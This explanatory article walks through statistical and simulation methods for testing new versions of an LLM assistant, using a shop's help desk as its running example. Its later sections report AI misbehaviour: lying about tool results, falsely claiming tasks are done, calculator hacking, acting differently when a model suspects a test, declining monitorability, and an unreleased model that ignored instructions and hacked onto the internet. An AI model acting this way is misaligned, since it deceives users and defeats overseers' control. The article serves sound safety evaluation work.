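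A test case needs more than the customer's message. For the kettle case, the shop also stores the order record, the help pages as they stood that day, and a note that any acceptable reply must tell the customer to stop using the kettle and offer the refund for faulty goods. Simplifying the material can make a case too easy. GitHub's password-finding tool has to classify one suspicious string in a piece of code, but the model sometimes classified a different string nearby because its name looked more like a secret. A test set with only one string per example would have missed this error.

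The shop then freezes the cases so that both versions get the same messages, order records and help pages. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends automatically running a small frozen set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the documents changes. The test checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias, but the replies need not match the old ones word for word.

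The shop should report results on past failures separately because these cases favour the candidate. On a case that the current version always fails, the candidate can do better but not worse. Chance adds to this advantage. If 100 cases each entered the set after a single failure, but the current version normally gets them right 70% of the time, running that same version again would "fix" about 70 of them. The shop should therefore run both versions afresh rather than compare the candidate's new replies with the current version's recorded failures.

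Engineers who revise a prompt each time they see the results gradually fit it to those particular cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the cases into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five cases, tune on roughly 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The guidance offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of cases in each set matters more.

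A frozen test set also goes out of date. Dropbox reviews low-scoring conversations from live use and adds the failures it finds to the next edition of its test set. The shop can do the same, and it must also correct the expected answers when the law on faulty goods changes. Whenever the set changes, the shop has to run the current version of its system again, because a score on the old edition is no longer a fair baseline.

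### Running and grading the cases

Both versions should run with the prompts, retrieval, filters and settings that customers would get. The shop replaces only the tools that have real effects, so that a test refund goes to a simulated account. It runs the two versions on the same day, in mixed order, so that a temporary fault at the provider doesn't affect only one of them.

Each version should answer every case several times, because replies vary even at low temperatures. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a degraded model, for example because of a configuration error. It advises testers to start with a small run, compare the results with published scores, and keep full logs of the replies and grades.

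The shop removes the version names and shuffles the replies before grading. A person who knows which reply comes from the new system may look harder for improvements, and a label such as "updated version" may affect a language model's grades. The graders should use the same written criteria, or rubric, for both versions. The shop matches the grades to the versions only after the graders have finished.

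### The paired comparison

In a test of 1,000 cases, the current version gets 850 right and the candidate gets 870. Grouping the cases by whether each version got them right shows which cases account for the difference.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Current version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

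The candidate fixed 60 cases and broke 40. Give each fixed case a score of +1, each broken case −1 and every other case 0. The average score is the gain, (60 − 40)/1,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The variance of the scores is

(60 + 40)/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0996,

and the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of cases to another, is

√(0.0996/1,000) ≈ 0.00998.

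The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 0.04 to 3.96 points.

An analyst who treated the two runs as unrelated samples would calculate

√[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.87 × 0.13)/1,000] ≈ 0.0155,

which gives an interval from −1.04 to 5.04 points. This interval is wider because it allows for the possibility that one version happened to get easier cases, which is impossible when both get the same ones.

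*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis for language models and gives the formulas. Pairing reduces the error whenever the two versions tend to get the same questions wrong, and it needs no extra data. When a tenth of the cases change result, as here, the shop needs about 1,950 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. It would need about 4,700 per version if each were tested on a separate set.

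Pairing can also reduce the number of cases needed to test safety. In the earlier calculation, each version needed 17,300 cases to rule out a rise of 0.3 percentage points in a 1% harm rate. If half of each version's harmful replies occur on the same cases as the other's, about 8,700 shared cases are enough. Pairing barely reduces the number needed if the two versions never fail on the same case.

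The result in the table is still only just positive. Under an exact sign test, the chance that 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 is 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. Calling the gain established because 0.04 is above zero would mean relying on an approximation.

### Newly broken cases

Now let the candidate fix 40 cases and break 40. Both versions get 850 right and the estimated gain is zero, but 40 customers who would have had a correct answer from the current version get a wrong one from the candidate. The rate of newly broken cases is their share of the cases that the current version got right:

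40/850 ≈ 4.7%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found negative flips, questions that the old version answers correctly and the new version gets wrong, in real model releases. In one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. They compared five pairs of small open models on several benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Depending on the pair, they analysed 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved, and the new model failed 10 to 17 of them. The models had at most nine billion parameters and did not use a separate reasoning phase, so these counts are weak evidence of how often a large reasoning model fails questions that its predecessor answered correctly.

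Sheng and Lu also looked for ways to predict which cases would break. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For code and harder mathematics, adding a measure of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but present this only as a proof of concept, so a company still has to run the cases.

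Some broken cases are due to random variation in the model's outputs. Suppose the current version always gets 770 of the 1,000 cases right, always gets 70 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 160, so it averages 850 correct. If the shop runs this version twice and compares the results, it should expect about 40 fixed and 40 broken cases, even though the version is the same.

Comparing the current version with itself is a useful check for this reason, and repeated runs also help. If a case goes from five correct replies out of five to none, the change is very unlikely to be an accident, since a case with an even chance of a correct reply would do this about once in 1,000 comparisons. The shop can learn almost nothing from a case that goes from three out of five to two.

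*CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument from earlier work on toxicity detection that regressions are better tracked by slice, a group of cases with similar meaning on which the system should do about equally well. A single case is too fine a unit for this, and the overall average is too coarse. If 25 of the shop's 40 newly broken cases concern electrical faults, the problem deserves attention even if the average has not changed.

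An average score can hide large differences between languages. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, a pilot study of a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution, Meng (2026) asked the system 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but the score depended on the language for 14 of the questions, and the largest gap was 9 points. Meng, who works for a technology company, describes the results as preliminary, and 27 questions are too few to show how common such gaps are.

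Checking many slices produces false alarms, just as testing several success metrics does. With 20 independent slices, a harmless change has a 40% chance of appearing to lower performance on at least one. The shop can check a suspicious result by writing or collecting new cases of the same kind.

### Noise from sampling, related questions and small test sets

Miller separates two sources of error in a score. One is the choice of questions, since another sample might have been easier. The other is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Asking each question K times and averaging the results reduces only the second source. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, the variance of a model's average score becomes

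(1 + 2/K)/3

times what it was with one answer. Four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation unless users will get the lower setting too, because otherwise the test measures a different system. Lowering it can also increase the error that comes from the choice of questions, by making the model's scores differ more from question to question. At zero temperature, for example, a model may always get right a true-or-false question that it previously got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it previously got right 40% of the time.

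Miller gave formulas for how much repeated answers help but did not measure the benefit across real models. Wang (2025) measured it on more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers to the same question typically added more error than the choice of questions, so repeated runs were worthwhile. On HumanEval, if two models each get about half the problems right, an unpaired test with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing the results by problem reduces the required gap to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

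Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to a(1 − a), where a is one model's accuracy. For the shop, the rule gives 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, fairly close to the 0.0996 in the worked example.

Related questions, like Facchini's repeated founder names, can make a test seem more precise than it is. If the shop builds its 1,000 cases from 100 situations, each in ten wordings, the candidate may fix or break all ten wordings at once. If the ten always change together, the test contains only 100 independent observations, and the interval around the two-point gain widens from about ±2 points to about ±6. A clustered standard error corrects for this by accounting for how similar the results are within each group of related cases. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with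 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

The number of questions needed depends on how much their scores vary. In one example, Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference requires 969 independent questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two sets of scores, when it should be 1/12 because each set has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. The corrected figure is about 730, but this assumes that scores don't vary between repeated answers to the same question, so 1,000 remains a sensible target.

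The usual intervals also fail in small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the standard formula for large samples, but if a version gets 30 out of 30 cases right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the version's true accuracy could be lower. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 runs from about 89% to 100%. In simulations, the clustered version of the standard formula was also unreliable with little data.

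Small tests can detect large drops in performance. Dropbox runs about 150 questions for every proposed change to Dash and gets results in under ten minutes. If a tenth of the questions have different results between the two versions, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about seven percentage points, but will usually miss a fall of two. Dropbox therefore runs larger sets later, before a change reaches users.

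NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because only the second includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The shop needs the first measure to check whether its past failures have returned, and the second to estimate from its random sample of messages how the candidate will do with next month's customers.

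NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. This gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. Several models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the tables, their results varied more between questions, so adding questions would help more. On the fallacies, they varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated runs would help more.

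### Checking the grader

None of these calculations corrects for a grader's errors, which can make a real difference harder to see if they affect both versions equally, or create a false one if they favour one version. Suppose the current version is right 85% of the time and the candidate 87%, and a language model grader passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. The measured scores would be 83.75% and 85.25%, shrinking the true two-point gain to 1.5 points. Now suppose both versions are right 85% of the time, but the candidate's bad replies sound more convincing and the grader passes 30% of them. The scores are again 83.75% and 85.25%, even though the candidate is no better.

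Language model graders have several known biases of this kind. Some favour longer replies, some favour whichever reply they read first, and some favour text in their own style. To test for the first two, the shop can lengthen a reply without adding information, or swap the order of two replies, and see whether the grader's preference changes. To guard against the grader's preference for its own style, the shop can grade a sample with a model from another company. Meng's review of earlier work also lists sensitivity to format. When Ahmed and colleagues used exam-like language to ask a model to fix code, it more often put the answer in the required kind of block, but the fix was no more likely to pass their check, so a grader that rewarded the block would have wrongly reported an improvement.

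The basic check is to have people grade a random sample of the same replies. Overall agreement is a poor summary, because a grader that passes everything will agree with people 85% of the time if 85% of the replies are good. The shop should instead calculate how often the grader passes bad replies and how often it fails good ones, separately for each version. A random sample of 200 replies may contain only 30 bad ones, and if the grader passes 6 of them, the 95% interval for how often it passes bad replies runs from about 10% to 37%.

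The sample can also correct the score. Prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that the International Network suggests, starts with the grader's average over all replies and adds the average difference between human and machine grades in the sample:

corrected score = machine average + average of (human grade − machine grade).

The correction works whichever way the grader is biased, if the sample is random and the human grades are right. Human grades are not always right. People disagree with one another, and they can disagree with a language model, as physicians did in the Kenyan trial.

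Serious cases need human attention even when the automatic grader's confidence seems high. In Meng's pilot, the grader labelled some low-scoring replies "excellent". GitHub uses its grader to sort cases. People review those with a large potential impact, low confidence or conflicting judgements, and spot-check those that seemed clear. At Dropbox, engineers review 5–10% of the test set by hand for each release.

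Scores can't be compared if the grader changes at the same time as the system. If the old grader gave the current version 85% and a new grader gives the candidate 87%, the candidate may still be worse, because the new grader might have given the current version 88%. The shop should keep the current version's replies and regrade them with the new grader. Since a provider may alter the grader's model without notice, it also helps to grade a fixed set of human-scored replies at every run. The Dropbox team compares its graders with human labels every few weeks and revises the prompt or replaces the model when the two diverge.

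### Harm from ordinary changes

A team usually tests for the thing it meant to improve, but a change may also do damage in areas that seem unrelated to it. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompt edits. Changing one word in an instruction could badly reduce the accuracy of Dash's citations.

Changes to a model's weights carry a similar risk. *ReCatcher* (2025) tested the Python code models wrote after fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of two models) and new releases. Merging a coding model with a general-purpose one such as Llama 2 made some aspects of the code, including its logical correctness, up to 18% worse. Abbas and colleagues argue that repeated fine-tuning can erase abilities a company has already checked, and that successive releases can change behaviour while average scores rise.

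*ReCatcher* measured code quality, so its results do not show how much safety a model loses after harmless training. The retrieval experiment with Llama-3-8B showed that an ordinary change can weaken safety, but it changed the model's input, not its weights, so its figures cannot be applied to fine-tuning.

Another ordinary change is compression, often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The International Network lists it among the causes of degraded service that are hard to detect from average results. A provider may offer a compressed copy under the same model name, so the shop should test the copy its customers will use.

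The shop has to score its safety cases separately to see a loss of safety. Suppose it trains the assistant on friendly conversations and then runs 1,000 ordinary cases and 200 about dangerous products. The new version fixes 12 ordinary cases and breaks none, but it breaks 12 safety cases and fixes none. The average across all 1,200 cases is unchanged, yet failures on the safety cases have risen by six percentage points. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about once in 2,000 tries, so the change is unlikely to be chance. The shop should also run both sets before and after compressing the model, and count refusals as well as harmful replies.

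### What stored cases leave out

Stored cases come from what people did with an earlier system or from what testers thought of, so they may miss new uses that a new version attracts. If the shop starts letting customers send photographs, rerunning its old messages, however many times, will not show how the assistant reacts to a blurred picture of a cord or a photograph of the wrong kettle.

The customer's later messages in a stored conversation are also fixed. Her second message answered the current version's first reply, so it may make no sense after the candidate version's reply. Testers can limit grading to the next reply, or have another model play the customer. Neither method shows whether a real customer would have understood the advice, lost patience, asked for a human or got her refund.

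Pairing does not solve the problem of models that detect when they are being tested. The International Network cautions that models may do this without mentioning it in their text. If the candidate detects more tests than the current version and behaves more carefully when it does, it will look safer even if it treats customers no better.

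## Replaying real conversations through a version not yet released

A test is harder for a model to recognise if the inputs come straight from real use, and the shop can use such inputs without showing customers the candidate's replies. In shadow running, the shop's software copies each live message to the candidate as it arrives. The current version answers the customer, and the software logs the candidate's answer. In deployment simulation, the shop takes past conversations, cuts each one off just after a customer's message, and has the candidate write the next reply.

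In shadow running, both versions get the same message, order records and help pages at the same moment, and the shop also learns how fast the candidate is under real load. But the shop pays for two replies to every message, and it can collect cases only as fast as customers write. A simulation can run through a month of conversations overnight and be rerun whenever the engineers change the prompt. It uses the same conversations, but the records and help pages may have changed since they took place. For example, a parcel that was on its way last month has now arrived.

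Neither method captures how the customer would react to the candidate's reply. If the candidate asks the kettle's owner for a serial number before mentioning the scorched cord, she never sees the question, so the log contains no evidence of whether she would have looked for the number, given up or gone on using the kettle. As with stored test cases, her later messages respond to the current version's replies, so in practice both methods test one reply at a time.

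A language model can play the customer to keep the conversation going, but Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes two studies from 2026 in which these simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people role-play 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated customers. Assistants scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Liang Chen compared simulators' replies with those of real customers in 2,790 conversations in which an AI agent had tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service. Among customers who did not buy, resistance appeared 25.1% of the time in the real conversations and 13.5% of the time in the simulated ones, so a company that relied on these simulators could overrate a pushy assistant.

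### How OpenAI simulated its deployments

The largest test of deployment simulation comes from OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "thinking" versions. The method has five steps:

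1. Choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs.
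5. After release, run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Replaying conversations gives a forecast of r_c(X), the rate at which an unreleased version X will show behaviour c once it is in use. The forecast is r_c(X → Y), the rate of c among X's replies to conversations collected from a deployed version Y.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concerned misalignment, such as inventing the result of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The other used "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its system cards, but they were available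 for only nine of the behaviours. The researchers converted the results into expected real-world rates by fitting a line to data from three earlier models.

### Direction and size of the changes

The simulation was good at predicting which behaviours would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases across all 20 behaviours. In the subset of these cases that the challenging prompts also covered, its predictions were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on the prompts.

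The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the prompts in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers studied in retrospect. Three of the prompts' six errors concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the prompts in 16.

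Predicting the actual rates proved harder. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are far more common than others; GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Any forecast that gets such differences roughly right, including one that copies last year's rates, will correlate well with the real rates.

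The comparison with the old rates is therefore a better test. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases of misbehaviour they found in N real replies, using

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the result less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the old rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no advantage on average (p = 0.66).

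Three behaviours explain most of that average. The simulation accurately forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, predicting 198 times in 100,000 replies when the real figure was 207. The rate under GPT-5.2 was 65. But it forecast 127 fabricated facts when there were 322, and the old rate of 268 was much closer. Its worst miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The old rate of 11.0 was off by a factor of about three.

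The simulation predicted the rate after release better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. It is therefore useful as a warning of large changes, although a company cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results used to check them. After looking at the results, they found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from challenging prompts, and the other had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made the simulation look worse by comparison.

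| Forecasts | p-value against the old rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not beat either rival at the 5% significance level. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

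### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could replay its own conversations through it and split each error into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. The first ratio on the right compares rates that differ only in the source of the conversations, so it measures the error from using older traffic. The second compares simulated with real GPT-5.4 and measures the error from the environment, such as tools that respond differently. These errors can offset each other. For example, if old traffic inflates a rate by half and the environment halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

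Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. The shop can check for this problem before it has a candidate by replaying the current version's conversations back through it. If the rates differ from those in the logs, the simulation is causing the difference.

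Traffic is harder to control. Using the earlier GPT-5 models, the researchers compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week within one deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the typical behaviour, the variation within a deployment was larger. The reverse was true only for the most changeable behaviours, roughly the top quarter. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI changing the system prompt or making other adjustments while the model was in use, rather than from users behaving differently. Either way, a model's misbehaviour rate is not fixed, so anyone comparing the last week of an old version with the first week of a new one could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the change. The finding also suggests that simulations should use the most recent conversations, whereas this study drew on longer periods.

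OpenAI has since used the method for a real release. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two simulations removes any distortion that affects both equally. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, with no other significant changes. It judged the increase acceptable because the rate remained low. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories would seem to change by chance alone.

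The environment had improved by then, and simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so it did not complete the fifth step for that release.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts also describe what the model writes, and other safeguards may block some of it before it reaches a user. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a safety claim should apply only to the level its evidence comes from. In one of its tests, the same scaffold (the software around a model) raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another's unchanged. This is another reason for the shop to keep its filters on during a replay.

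### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Using real conversations makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, simulations and traditional tests, and asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and, as OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones. They often recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. When the copies mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

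The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests. Broader reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from traditional tests. On each of the three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

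In this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a forecast needs a new model to continue an old model's. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a partial check from outside OpenAI. Six models from three companies judged one another's real transcripts, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Transcripts by Anthropic's Claude models seemed more like real use than those by OpenAI's or Google's models, whichever model judged them. The difference remained when the judges first rewrote as many as the last nine messages themselves. The effect may be smaller when one GPT-5 model continues another's conversation, but replacing the last reply does not remove every trace of the original model.

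Li and colleagues also asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so future models may recognize tests that current models mistake for real use.

Telling a model that it is live does little to stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt said they were live still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Ordinary faults can also raise suspicion. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant wrote that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and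 that this seems to happen in real use as well as in simulations.

These measurements show how often a model could behave differently because it suspects a test, not whether it does. A low rate of recognition is therefore reassuring, but a high rate does not by itself invalidate a result.

### Simulated tools

If the shop replayed last month's kettle conversation with its tools switched on, the candidate might send the customer a second refund. Agents that write code or browse the web can do more damage, including to people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate incident the same month, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep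 its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for training frontier models with no live internet access and warns against relying on isolated test environments alone.

With its tools switched off, an agent cannot open a file and will not behave as it does in normal use, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. When the candidate model issued a command, the simulator wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as the simulator.

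The simulator did badly until the researchers gave it more information and tools. They let it see the original session, so it could return the recorded result when the candidate repeated an old command. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run some commands, and a searchable collection of tool responses from other sessions. It could read from network services but not change them. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

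GPT-5.4 both judged the endings and simulated the tools, and the researchers tuned its instructions for both tasks over eight rounds, so another judge might find flaws that it missed. As a more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with simulated tools and found rates of misalignment close to the real ones. The recorded session helps least when a candidate acts differently from its predecessor, which is also when new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear. Read-only access also carries some risk, since a search query can itself reveal a customer's name or a company secret.

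### Public conversations and outside checks

Only a developer has its own production logs, and privacy limits which of them it can use. OpenAI analysed conversations only from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying information first. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results are weak evidence about those uses. If people discuss their most sensitive problems in temporary chats, the forecasts may be least reliable for the conversations that could do the most harm.

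Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5 models to forecast how often the models would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less.

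Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat forecasts and real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat test at close to its real rate, even though the conversations are years older than the behaviour. But forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they resemble the shop's help desk much more than a long coding session.

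Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but the two judges could share a bias.

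These public-data studies also come from OpenAI. No other developer appears to have published such forecasts and checked them against its own traffic. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its 21-fold error and the unfavourable corrections, but outsiders cannot rerun the main analysis without the logs. They could repeat the WildChat part, and an independent body with confidential access to a developer's data could check the rest.

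### Rare failures, longer conversations and new features

A simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A model that answers a billion messages a day would fail that way about 100 times daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

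Finding a new kind of misbehaviour also requires an audit that can detect it. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 35,000 conversations would have appeared about 20 times, and they assumed that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. Their evidence is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in simulated GPT-5.1 replies before that model's release.

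Importance sampling can make rare failures easier to count. Testers draw replies from a less safe model, with probabilities q, and weight each harmful reply y by how much less likely the real model, with probabilities p, is to write it:

P(harm) = average over draws from q of [p(y)/q(y) if y is harmful, otherwise 0].

If harm occurs once in a million replies from the real model and once in 1,000 from the less safe one, each harmful reply sampled from the less safe model gets an average weight of 1/1,000, and testers need far fewer samples to see one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this technique to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given question. Pernice and Aranguri used a related method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They mixed a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant and needed a thirtieth of the usual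 number of runs. Such methods deal with rare replies to known questions and don't supply questions that nobody has asked yet.

Graders can also miss harm, particularly when they rely on the model's reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that monitors can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions less reliably than they could with GPT-5.6 Sol, a decline in what it calls monitorability. If that continues, the same grader could report less misbehaviour in a newer model only because it misses more of it.

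The restriction to single replies may matter more for some harms than for others. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, Kumari reports that in November 2026 Anthropic called for tests that follow how a conversation develops, because a model may respond well at first but give in after a user reframes a request several times.

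New features are the hardest to test this way because old conversations contain no examples of their use. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. OpenAI met this problem in 2026 with a model built to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who used the model internally ran into failures that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sessions before it let a limited group use the model again.

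## Randomised tests on live users

An A/B test shows how real users react to a candidate version, which a replay cannot do. The company randomly assigns users to the current version or the candidate, then compares outcomes between the two groups. The test exposes some users to the candidate's mistakes.

### Running an A/B test

Suppose the shop's engineers write a new prompt instructing the assistant to check the rule on faulty goods before turning anyone away. They first write down a hypothesis that the data could contradict: the new prompt will raise the share of customers who get what they are owed within 14 days from 60% to 62%.

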